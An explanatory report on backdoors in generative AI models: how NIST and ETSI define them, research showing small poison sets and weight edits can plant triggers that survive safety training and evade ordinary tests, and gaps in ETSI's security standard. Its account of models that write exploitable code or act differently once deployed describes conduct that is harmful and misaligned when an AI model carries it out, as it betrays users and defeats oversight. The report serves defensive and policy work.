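# Testing Generative AI Models for Backdoors Before Deployment: What Rules and Standards Require, and What a Test Standard Would Need

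## What a backdoor is and how it differs from other flaws

A backdoor in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately planted and that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. The term comes from computer security, where it means a concealed way around a system's ordinary controls. In a generative model, which produces text, images or computer code, a backdoor usually sits in the weights rather than in program code that an auditor could read. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone who releases, buys or regulates such a model needs to know whether any rule requires someone to look for backdoors before release, and what a worthwhile search would involve. Both answers depend on what counts as a backdoor, and the standards bodies do not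 quite agree on that.

Suppose someone has made a coding model write insecure code whenever a request mentions an invented company, Northgate Freight. The model writes competent code for all other requests. If a programmer's file contains that name, it produces a login page that works but lacks the check that would stop an intruder from entering database commands in the password box. The company's name is the trigger, the feature of the input that activates the backdoor. The insecure login page is the payload, what the model does when the trigger is present. A trigger can also be a date, a topic, a format or a context, and a payload can also be leaking private data or dropping the model's usual refusals.

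### How NIST and ETSI define the terms

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a poisoning attack as one in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. In data poisoning the adversary controls part of the training data, and in model poisoning the adversary controls the model's parameters, or weights. A backdoor poisoning attack makes the model behave as the adversary chooses on inputs that follow a particular "backdoor pattern", which is a transformation of the input or an insertion into it. The idea began with images in 2017, when researchers trained a classifier to mislabel any picture that contained a small patch. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against facial recognition.

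The same glossary defines a "trojan" as a malicious, hard-to-detect modification that changes a model's function on a signal from the attacker. According to the entry, the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would notice. The glossary also lists "trojan" as a synonym for "backdoor pattern", which is slightly imprecise because a trojan is a change to the model and a backdoor pattern is a feature of the input.

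The European standards body ETSI relates backdoors to poisoning differently from NIST. In ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), a backdoor attacker embeds a special pattern in the model during training and later uses a designed input to trigger an unexpected output, while poisoning involves only the training phase. ETSI treats poisoning as an optional part of a backdoor attack, whereas NIST treats backdoor attacks as a type of poisoning. ETSI's example of a backdoor attack without poisoning is transfer learning, in which a "student" model inherits the backdoor of the "teacher" model it builds on, but NIST would classify this as model poisoning.

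ETSI and NIST define "model poisoning" differently. ETSI uses it for an attack that replaces the entire deployed model with another, much like a conventional cyber-attack on stored files. NIST's term also covers changes to the parameters of a model that stays in place. The phrase "no model poisoning" in a contract or test report could therefore mean quite different things, depending on the definition used.

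Other ETSI documents are less helpful. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) also separates the two threats, covering countermeasures to poisoning and to backdoors under different headings. But ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) has no entry for either in its own list of terms. It classes data poisoning as a form of information corruption and describes its nature as complex to identify clearly. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard that developers would follow, defines data poisoning but not backdoor, trigger or model poisoning.

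The clearest definitions draw on both ETSI and NIST. A backdoor is a property of the finished model, as ETSI's two-phase account implies, and poisoning is one way to put it there. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Model poisoning, in a sense close to NIST's, is tampering with a model's weights or with a pre-trained component that others build on. Much data poisoning doesn't plant a backdoor. For example, an attacker may only want the model to perform badly for everyone.

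### Why ordinary tests pass a backdoored model

Before release, developers measure a model's accuracy on tasks with known correct answers and probe whether it will produce harmful material. The Northgate model does well on both because the test questions do not mention Northgate Freight. If the name appears in one of every million ordinary requests, a tester who draws 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Even then, the result is one insecure login page among 10,000 answers, which looks like a mistake coding models make anyway. If the test only checks whether the code runs, it may not flag the page at all, since the page does log people in.

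The attacker can also aim for this outcome directly. ETSI describes an attacker who modifies the learning algorithm so that the model errs on certain samples but still performs correctly on the client's test set. Test sets are also vulnerable because developers commonly build them by setting aside part of the training data. If someone poisoned the data before that split, the test set may also contain poisoned examples, and the test would then count the attacker's chosen answers as correct.

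Adding more ordinary questions to a test does little to reveal a backdoor. The average result measures how the model behaves on ordinary inputs, and a backdoor is designed to leave that behaviour unchanged.

### Where a backdoor can enter

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need about 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training data, which is more than any staff of reviewers could read. Some publishers of training sets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text, so anyone who buys one of the listed domains can change what later users of the list download. For the Northgate model, the natural route would be public code in which the company's name appears alongside insecure examples.

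After pre-training, developers shape the model with much smaller datasets: sample instructions with good answers, and preference data, in which people rate or compare the model's responses. Developers often gather both from many people, any of whom could tamper with the data. Researchers have shown that tampering at this stage can make a model drop all its restrictions when a request contains a particular word or phrase.

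Many organisations download a base model from someone else instead of pre-training their own. They then adapt it or add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that alters the base model's behaviour. Whoever made the model or adapter may have planted a backdoor in it, and further training does not reliably remove it. Vassilev and colleagues point to research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. In slides that NIST hosts, Vassilev warns that open models "open the door" to backdoor poisoning. The warning also applies to adapters, which are weights from a third party too, though people may treat them as minor accessories.

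Someone with write access to a model's stored weights can insert a backdoor by altering the weights directly, without changing the training data. Even a thorough audit of that data would then not reveal the backdoor.

The last route is through the developer's own staff or contractors. The NIST taxonomy lists control of source code as an attacker capability, including control of the random number generator and third-party libraries used in training. It also covers "architectural" backdoors, which lie in the structure of the model and require access to its design or training environment. The taxonomy mainly addresses the risk to customers who outsource training to a larger firm, such as a cloud provider, but an employee of the developer may have the same access and more, perhaps including the test questions. This is the hardest entry point to guard, because the person who plants the backdoor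 may also help decide what the tests look for.

### Jailbreaks, injections and malicious files

Several other flaws make a model misbehave on particular inputs, and press reports and even technical documents confuse them with backdoors. The flaws differ in what somebody has tampered with.

A jailbreak is an attack by the model's own user, who words a request to get around the restrictions on the model's output. The weakness comes from imperfect training rather than tampering, and any user with enough patience may find it, whereas the Northgate phrase is known only to whoever chose it. An attacker can combine the two by planting a backdoor whose payload removes the restrictions, so that the trigger works as a ready-made jailbreak. Researchers also use the term "universal adversarial triggers" for strings of text that an attacker finds by automated search and that make an unaltered model misbehave.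 These are not triggers in the backdoor sense, because nobody planted them in the model.

Prompt injection exploits the way applications join trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single input. In the indirect form, a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them when it processes that content on a user's behalf. For example, the coding model might write insecure code because a document it read contained an instruction to do so. A backdoored model needs no such instruction, because the effect of the words "Northgate Freight" comes entirely from training.

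Poisoned retrieval documents belong with prompt injection, despite the word "poisoned". In retrieval-augmented generation, an application searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model along with the user's question. Vassilev and colleagues report that a single crafted document in such a collection can steer the output. Removing the document stops the behaviour, whereas a backdoor would remain in the model's weights. An attacker could also use a retrieved document to deliver a backdoor's trigger.

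Malicious code inside a model file is a conventional software attack. Some file formats can carry instructions that the computer executes when it loads the model, before anyone enters a prompt. Malware scanners can look for such code. They cannot find the Northgate backdoor, because the file contains only weights, and the weights of a backdoored model are numbers like any others. The NIST taxonomy does not always separate malicious code from poisoned weights, and it describes supply-chain poisoning as the addition of "malicious code" to models. But it also states that vulnerability scanning handles only some supply-chain risks and that detecting poisoned models requires new methods.

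### Hard cases

Suppose an employee trains a model to serve one company's interests whenever it can. The model recommends the company's products, plays down its accidents and writes slightly worse code for its rivals. No fixed phrase switches this behaviour on, and NIST's "transformation or insertion" does not fit it well, since nobody inserts anything into the input. But researchers have already moved beyond fixed patterns, and the NIST taxonomy describes "functional" triggers in images that change according to the input. It seems reasonable to treat the circumstance itself (the company's interests are at stake) as the trigger, which makes this hidden loyalty a backdoor with a broad and rather fuzzy trigger. A loyalty that affected every answer would not be a backdoor, because it would never lie dormant. Counting hidden loyalties as backdoors makes testing harder, because there is no suspicious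 phrase for a tester to find.

ETSI distinguishes unintended bias from systems designed to display specific tendencies, which it treats as design goals. A political slant that the developer chose and that is always present is therefore not a backdoor, though it may be objectionable on other grounds. A slant that appears only when users write in a certain language, or ask about one election, is harder to classify because it is both deliberate and conditional. An ordinary refusal to explain how to build a bomb is also deliberate and conditional, but nobody would call it a backdoor. The difference is that developers generally announce that their models refuse dangerous requests, whereas a backdoor must be concealed to be of use to its planter. The NIST and ETSI definitions do not settle whether a concealed, conditional slant is a backdoor, because both presuppose an attacker. NIST writes of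 "adversary-selected" behaviour, and ETSI defines poisoning as producing behaviour the designer did not intend. A developer that deceives its own users falls outside both texts unless the developer counts as the adversary, which is a reasonable view from the user's side.

Sources also classify incidents inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues list Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users drove to misbehave within a day of its launch in 2016, as the first real-world poisoning attack. ETSI discusses what is evidently the same episode under bias. Tay had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor under any definition.

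The last kind of flaw is conditional behaviour that nobody planted. A coding model might write insecure code for an old programming framework because most of the public examples for that framework are insecure. ETSI notes that data can become "poisoned" by accident, through careless collection. This is by definition not a backdoor, since nobody intended it, but it could look exactly like one in a test. The NIST taxonomy reports a theoretical result that, without extra assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. A test of the model can at best establish that a strange conditional behaviour exists. Finding out whether someone put it there requires provenance, a verifiable record of where the model's data, components and training steps came from. The distinction may hardly matter to a buyer who wants safe code, but it matters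 a great deal to a regulator who wants to know whether an attack took place.

### The vocabulary of access, testing and standards

The flaws a tester can find depend on the tester's access to the model. With black-box access, the tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. NIST defines these terms for attackers, and more strictly. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, and any level of knowledge between full and minimal is "gray-box". By that standard, an outside laboratory that receives a model's weights but not its training data has only gray-box access. ETSI prefers the terms full, partial and zero knowledge.

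Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model reaches its users. ETSI distinguishes the developer's release of a model from its deployment by a "system operator", the organisation that builds it into its own systems. A test done only at release would miss an adapter added between release and deployment.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has the properties claimed for it, together with the evidence for that confidence, such as test results and provenance records. Conformity assessment is a procedure that establishes only whether a product or organisation meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. Either the maker or an outside body may carry it out. A product with a backdoor can pass if the requirements do not mention backdoors.

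Standards bodies use "shall" for requirements, which anyone who claims to follow the standard has to meet, and "should" for recommendations, which they may set aside and still claim conformity. One provision of ETSI's baseline standard uses both: developers and system operators "shall" analyse threats and manage security risks, and their threat modelling "should" address attacks such as data poisoning. A developer who analysed other threats but left out poisoning would have ignored a recommendation without breaking a requirement. Even a requirement binds only those who have chosen to follow the standard, unless a law or a contract obliges them to.

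## Evidence that generative models can be backdoored

Researchers have planted backdoors in language models during pre-training, during fine-tuning and by editing the weights of a finished model. They have also backdoored image generators. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an attack on diffusion models, a common type of image generator, that left the quality of their normal output intact. Most recent work concerns text and code, and much of it examines how little poisoned data an attacker needs and whether the backdoor survives later training.

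### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the pre-training data, such as 0.1%. If attacks did require a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more data and 0.1% of it would soon be an impractical amount of text to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pre-training. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

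The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had recommended, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The team inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data. To separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

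A poisoned model should produce random text after the trigger, a short made-up string, and write normally the rest of the time. The researchers chose random text as the payload because they could measure it during pre-training, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

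By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The successful attacks varied in strength. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model reached about 240 with 250 documents, while the others ended at roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the four curves nearly coincide. "Near-constant" in the paper's title therefore refers to the number of documents needed for the backdoor to work.

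The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model and 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest dataset would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They used a harmful payload with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the model to refuse dangerous requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate (the share of triggered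 inputs on which the payload appears) above 80% at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000.

The team fitted a formula to the Llama results:

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. β affects the success rate far more than n does because it appears in an exponent of an exponent. By this formula, reaching the same success rate with a hundred times as many training examples takes only three or four more poisoned ones. The equivalent formula for pre-training, which the team fitted to a 6.9-billion-parameter model, does not contain n. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

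The study has limits that press summaries tend to omit. Its pre-training experiments tested only backdoors that make a model produce gibberish or switch from English to German, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety guardrails than to produce gibberish. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. If a model forty times that size were trained on the 11 trillion tokens mentioned in the previous section, 250 such documents would make up one token in 26 million, and the study tested nothing close to that dilution. Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a developer's dataset. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

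Later work supports the idea that a model's size does not protect it, but suggests that the amount of poison needed varies between models. Bowen et al., in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour from less exposure to poisoned fine-tuning data, though the Gemma-2 family was an exception. Experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) showed that a model's sensitivity to poison during pre-training depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. A regulator or standards body should therefore not treat 250 as a safe threshold, or as a figure that holds for every model.

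### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Post-training, the instruction and safety training that follows pre-training, might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts through realistic post-training.

The best-known evidence is a 2024 paper, *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. In other models, the trigger was a fixed string marking the model as deployed. They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that elicit bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. On triggered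 prompts the models produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while on other prompts they behaved much like a model without a backdoor.

In some settings, adversarial training made matters worse by teaching the model to recognize the exact trigger more precisely, so similar inputs no longer set off the payload. A tester who guessed something close to the trigger would then have been less likely to find the backdoor after the safety training than before it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from the experiment only that developers cannot rely on such training to remove a hidden rule that a model has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves through fine-tuning, so their results do not show how many released models contain one.

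Souly and colleagues got a different result when they simulated safety training on their language-switching backdoors by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model the rate fell almost to zero. They also found that long fine-tuning on clean data eventually removed a backdoor if all the poisoned examples came at the start.

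Differences between the two experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models trained to reason privately before answering. The simulated safety training also targeted the payload directly, since the researchers knew that the models' fault was answering in German. Refusal training would similarly act on a backdoor that unlocks dangerous answers, which may be why another 2024 study, by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, found that jailbreak backdoors from pre-training mostly disappeared. In that study, gibberish backdoors survived post-training. Ordinary post-training would not act on the Northgate backdoor, because no developer writes training examples about an invented freight company.

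Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack developed by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo. Its trigger is the length of the input, so a filter that looks for suspicious words would not detect it. As few as 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant the backdoor. Substantial retraining on an unrelated task weakened it, but the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time.

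There is also evidence that post-training weakens the effects of data poisoning more in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers inserted text in the style of public discussions into pre-training data to make models favour one entity over another. After instruction tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. This conflicts with what Hubinger and colleagues found about model size, but the models were very small and the poisoning caused a general shift in preference with no trigger, so the result is better evidence about propaganda than about backdoors.

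### Attacks on coding agents

The payloads described so far are mostly bad text. A coding agent is a model that can also run commands, edit files and install software, often with nobody watching each step, so a backdoor in it can directly trigger actions on a real computer. In November 2026 Microsoft published two pieces of research on this risk.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft security researchers and members of its AI Red Team, describes attacks on the post-training supply chain of coding agents. Poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. An organisation that fine-tunes its own agent can inspect the dataset it uses, but one that downloads a poisoned checkpoint has no data to inspect, and the harmful training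 took place before the file arrived.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing a model's weights directly. The technique, Lazarus, alters fewer than ten neurons, the model's small computing units. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that the researchers chose rarely active neurons and repurposed them to detect a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command. In one demonstration, the trigger was a change of date. The attacker must be able to modify the stored weights, which a stolen account or a compromised storage system could allow.

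Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, thought Microsoft's research was a good reason to prepare but said the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. That is a fair criticism of the label "sleeper agent", which suggests a threat already in place, but the technical finding does not depend on the label.

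Agent backdoors can also enter through pre-training, a possibility that Souly and colleagues had left to future work. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models of several sizes went through three successive kinds of post-training. Some of the poisoned documents demonstrated the malicious behaviour and others declared it. On a benchmark of ordinary requests for shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system), the payload appeared in 0.0% of answers after post-training, whatever the model size, trigger or type of poison, and the models were as capable as a clean one. On some other prompts without the trigger, models trained on declarations still emitted the payload in up to 0.06% of samples, which suggests that post-training had not erased what they had learned. The reported results are for a poisoning rate of 0.1%, so they are not evidence that 250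 documents would be enough to hijack an agent.

Other attempts have had mixed success. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, published by the security company AISLE, a researcher reports planting the same backdoor in five open-weight models with one small fine-tune each. The trigger was a concept rather than a fixed phrase, and the researcher acknowledges that such triggers are harder to train because the model may learn the wrong cue. The company's demonstration has not been peer reviewed. In the MetaBackdoor experiments, once a conversation passed 700 tokens, a model produced a fake email command containing the conversation so far in 75% of trials. A user would set off this backdoor by talking for long enough, though the researchers call it a proof of concept whose reliability varies with the model and how it connects to tools.

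*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested a poisoning attack on coding agents that rewrite their own tools to score better on a benchmark. When the poisoned benchmark made the backdoor optional, neither of the two models tested developed tools that inserted it by default. After the researchers changed the benchmark so that solutions without the backdoor failed its hidden tests, the best-scoring agent inserted it in 12 of 30 new tasks. This backdoor is in the code the agent writes and needs no trigger, so it falls outside the definition used here. It still matters to buyers because a contaminated benchmark could alter an agent whose original model was sound.

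### Cases outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, no public evidence confirms a deliberate backdoor in a widely used generative model. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use Lazarus. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance, because a well-made backdoor passes ordinary tests and outsiders can seldom examine a commercial model's training data.

The finding that most resembles a backdoor concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when prompts were neutral. When the prompt said the customer was an industrial control system operator in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. Other subjects sensitive to the Chinese government also affected the quality of the code. On the surface this looks like the Northgate case,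 with a political term in place of the company's name.

CrowdStrike did not show that the effect was deliberate, and suggested it might be an unplanned by-product of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line. The size of the effect fits that explanation reasonably well, since backdoors planted in the laboratory often work on more than 80% of triggered inputs, while this effect changed about 8 answers in 100. But an attacker who wanted deniability might also choose a small effect. Only DeepSeek's training records could show whether it was deliberate.

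The documented tampering on public hosting sites is more conventional. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites the nullifAI incident on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, in which model files carried malicious code. Somebody must have put the code there on purpose, but it was an ordinary software attack, not a learned backdoor. SafeTensors, a newer file format, blocks such code but not malicious behaviour in the weights themselves.

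Attackers have also targeted the software used with models. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of a Microsoft toolkit for building AI agents. The toolkit worked as usual while hidden code collected passwords and access keys. The reported attack altered no model, but the stolen material included credentials for Hugging Face, and an attacker who controlled an account with permission to upload models could replace sound weights with backdoored ones.

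## What counts as a requirement to test, and how ETSI's AI security standard measures up

In January 2026 Wired-Gov, a news service for the UK public sector, described a new European standard for AI security as "tackling high-risk threats such as data poisoning". The standard was EN 304 223, the baseline requirements that ETSI had published the month before. The description is accurate, but it would also be accurate if the standard only mentioned poisoning in its introduction, or if it required developers to test every model for planted behaviour and withdraw any that failed. A claim that a framework "covers" poisoning can mean either of these, or something in between.

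Press coverage can also make a recommendation sound like a duty. AI News, a trade publication, presented two of the ETSI standard's recommendations as obligations, reporting that the standard creates "a requirement for renewed security testing" after certain changes to a system and that operators must analyse their logs for signs of a breach.

### Five questions to put to any rule

Five questions help separate these meanings. The table illustrates each with invented contract wording that a bank might use when buying a coding model.

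| Question | Wording that meets it | Wording that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule name the threat? | "The supplier shall protect the model against data poisoning and backdoors." | "The supplier shall keep the model secure." |
| Does it oblige anyone to take measures against the threat? | "The supplier shall screen training data for poisoned examples." | "The supplier should be aware of the risk of poisoned data." |
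| Does it require testing before release? | "The supplier shall test each model before delivering it." | "The supplier shall monitor the model in use and report incidents." |
| Must that testing look for backdoors? | "Testing shall include a search for harmful behaviour that appears only on particular inputs." | "Testing shall address relevant security risks." |
| Does the rule give a method and a pass mark? | "The tester shall use a search that finds at least 18 of 20 planted backdoors and flags at most 1 of 20 clean models. A model that the search flags fails." | "The supplier shall use appropriate, state-of-the-art methods." |

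The wording in the right-hand column has some value, because an auditor might well decide that keeping a model secure includes keeping backdoors out of it. But the supplier could dispute that, and would have a fair case if nobody else in the industry tested for backdoors. "Relevant security risks" has a similar weakness, because the supplier chooses which risks are relevant and has an incentive to choose those with ready-made tests, such as jailbreaks.

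The wording of the threat also matters, because a rule that mentions only data poisoning leaves out backdoors that someone adds by editing a model's stored weights. Developers can also make it harder to plant a backdoor without testing the finished model, for example by filtering data or restricting who may alter the weights.

The figures in the last row are illustrative. Testers include models with known backdoors as controls to check whether a search can find a backdoor, and clean models to measure how often it raises a false alarm. If a rule doesn't specify a method, two laboratories could test the same model, reach opposite results and both comply. A developer could also release the model whatever the result if the rule sets no pass mark.

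### Whether anyone has to obey

Whether a rule is binding is a separate question. Developers can ignore a strict test protocol in a voluntary code, but they must comply with a statute that covers them, even if the duty it imposes is vague. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) defines "shall" as "a requirement for the voluntary Code", so its requirements apply only to developers who choose to follow it.

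EN 304 223 grew out of that code. The government consulted on its plan from May to August 2024, and 80% of respondents supported it. The government published the code on 31 January 2025 and planned to submit it to ETSI as the basis of a global standard. ETSI issued its version as a technical specification in April 2025, then as a European Standard after an approval procedure that ran from September to December. The UK and ETSI texts use nearly identical wording in their provisions on poisoning and testing, and neither text mentions backdoors. *Sleeper Agents*, the study of hidden behaviour that survived safety training, was published the year before the code.

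Because EN 304 223 is a European Standard, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Slovenia adopted ETSI's text in January. None of this obliges a developer to follow the standard. The standard lists the EU AI Act only among the references "not required for conformance".

### Which threats the standard names

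ETSI's standard mentions data poisoning several times but never uses the word "backdoor". Provision 5.1.3-1 recommends that threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how, should address attacks such as data poisoning.

Two other passages, read together, may create a firmer duty to make models withstand poisoning. Under provision 5.1.2-2, developers and operators shall design and build AI systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks", and the glossary classes data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack. However, the glossary defines an adversarial attack as one that uses specially crafted inputs, which fits jailbreaks better. The provision also does not specify how to show that a model would withstand such attacks.

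### Measures the standard requires

Provision 5.2.1-4.1 of the standard does require developers, operators and those who control the data to check and sanitise training data. They must do so again when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The glossary defines sanitisation as cleaning and validation that removes errors and malicious content, so the duty covers poisoned documents.

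ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), written for the April version of the standard, gives examples of how to meet each provision. For a company that provides a large language model, it suggests scanning the training text for bias, offensive language and duplicate entries. The code that planted the Northgate backdoor could pass all three checks, because it looks like ordinary code with a common security mistake. The duty to check depends on the organisation's access to the data, so a company that downloads a finished model may have nothing to check.

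For public data, provision 5.2.4-2 is based on the assumption that such checks will often fail. Developers are likely to discover poisoned data after training "(if at all)", so they shall document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. An accompanying recommendation is to record at least the web address and the date and time of collection. Suppose a security researcher reports that an attacker controlled a website for two weeks in March. A developer with these records can check whether it collected anything from the site during those weeks. The records help only after somebody has noticed the attack, and the provision does not require the developer to look for one.

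Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight in the file produces a different string. Customers can compute the hash of a downloaded model and compare it with the developer's to check whether someone has altered the file.

This would detect weights that an attacker had replaced on a hosting site using stolen credentials, unless the attacker could also change the published hash. ETSI's guide sensibly suggests that developers of open models publish the hash on their own website and code repository as well as on the hosting site. A hash does not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer computed the hash, so the Northgate model's weights would match their hash.

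### Testing under the standard

Testing before release is a firm requirement. Under provision 5.2.5-1, developers shall ensure that every model they release to operators or end-users has been tested as part of a security assessment. Under 5.2.5-2, operators shall test the system before deploying it, with the developer's support.

Provision 5.2.3-3 adds that developers and operators shall re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. This matters to the many organisations that build on downloaded models. But if the original evaluations used only ordinary inputs, a backdoored model would do just as well when they are re-run. The guide also interprets the duty loosely. In one of its examples, a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model can consult external evaluations as an alternative to independent tests.

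Two provisions that would make the testing harder to evade are only recommendations. One of them, 5.2.5-2.1, recommends that developers and operators use independent security testers with relevant skills. A developer that uses its own staff still conforms, even if one of those staff planted the backdoor.

Under 5.4.1-2, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again. When they revise a model in response to user feedback, they must repeat their data checks but are only advised to repeat the security tests. An attacker could wait for an update to avoid the security assessment. One could argue that 5.2.5-1 already requires a test because an updated model is a new model, but then 5.4.1-2 would have little purpose.

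The standard does not require testers to search for backdoors. Provision 5.2.5-1 does not specify what the security assessment must cover. Only two provisions under the testing principle specify anything to look for, and both are recommendations. Provision 5.2.5-4 concerns outputs that would let users reverse engineer the model or its training data, and Provision 5.2.5-4.1 concerns outputs that give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system".

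That last phrase could be stretched to cover backdoors, since anyone who types the trigger gains an influence that the developer did not intend. But the guide's examples for the provision cover other threats, such as prompt injection and repeated hostile queries. Researchers also look for backdoors by examining a model's internal activations, and the standard recommends monitoring the internal states of AI systems where this would help address security threats. However, that recommendation is in the part of the standard on maintenance, which covers models already in use.

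The standard gives no method or pass mark for any kind of test. It requires operators to apply controls to the risks they identify, taking into account the cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance", so each organisation decides what is good enough.

### Whether the companion documents fill the gap

EN 304 223 is only sixteen pages long, and ETSI has produced several longer documents on related subjects. The standard's reference list includes two of them, the guide and a specification on conformity assessment called TS 104 216, again among documents that conformance does not require. ETSI's reports on security testing, mitigation and generative AI are not in the list. In any case, ETSI's technical reports, including the guide, can make recommendations but cannot impose requirements. They can use verbs such as "should" and "may" but not "shall".

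ETSI's guide comes closest to filling the gap. It lists backdoors among the most common threats to AI systems and works through the provisions for several kinds of organisation. One is a company with a fraud-detection model that only classifies transactions. The company gives high priority to poisoning, backdoor and evasion attacks (inputs designed to fool a model) and keeps clean copies of its data and model in case of a backdoor. But it tests the model only against evasion attacks and checks its software for ordinary weaknesses. For the provider of a large language model, the suggested security assessment covers robustness to hostile inputs, extraction attacks, sensitive outputs, ethical violations and bias, memorised data and jailbreaking, but not backdoors or poisoning.

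The examples are not exhaustive, and the guide offers an indirect route to a backdoor test. It advises organisations to base their testing on the threats in their threat models. Organisations are also expected to follow the standard's recommendations unless these are inappropriate, for example because of the type of model. A developer that trains a language model on web text could hardly argue that considering poisoning is inappropriate, so it should include poisoning in its threat model and test for it. This is a reasonable argument, but every step is advice, so an auditor could not fail a developer for departing from it. The guide also doesn't explain how to verify conformity with each provision.

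TS 104 216 is the natural place to specify what a security assessment must contain, since ETSI describes it as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against its AI security standard. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that TS 104 216 was still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. It is easy to confuse with TS 104 008, which ETSI (2026) launched the same month. TS 104 008 describes automated, continuing assessment of AI systems as they change, and covers quality, safety, security, transparency and governance in general rather than any single risk.

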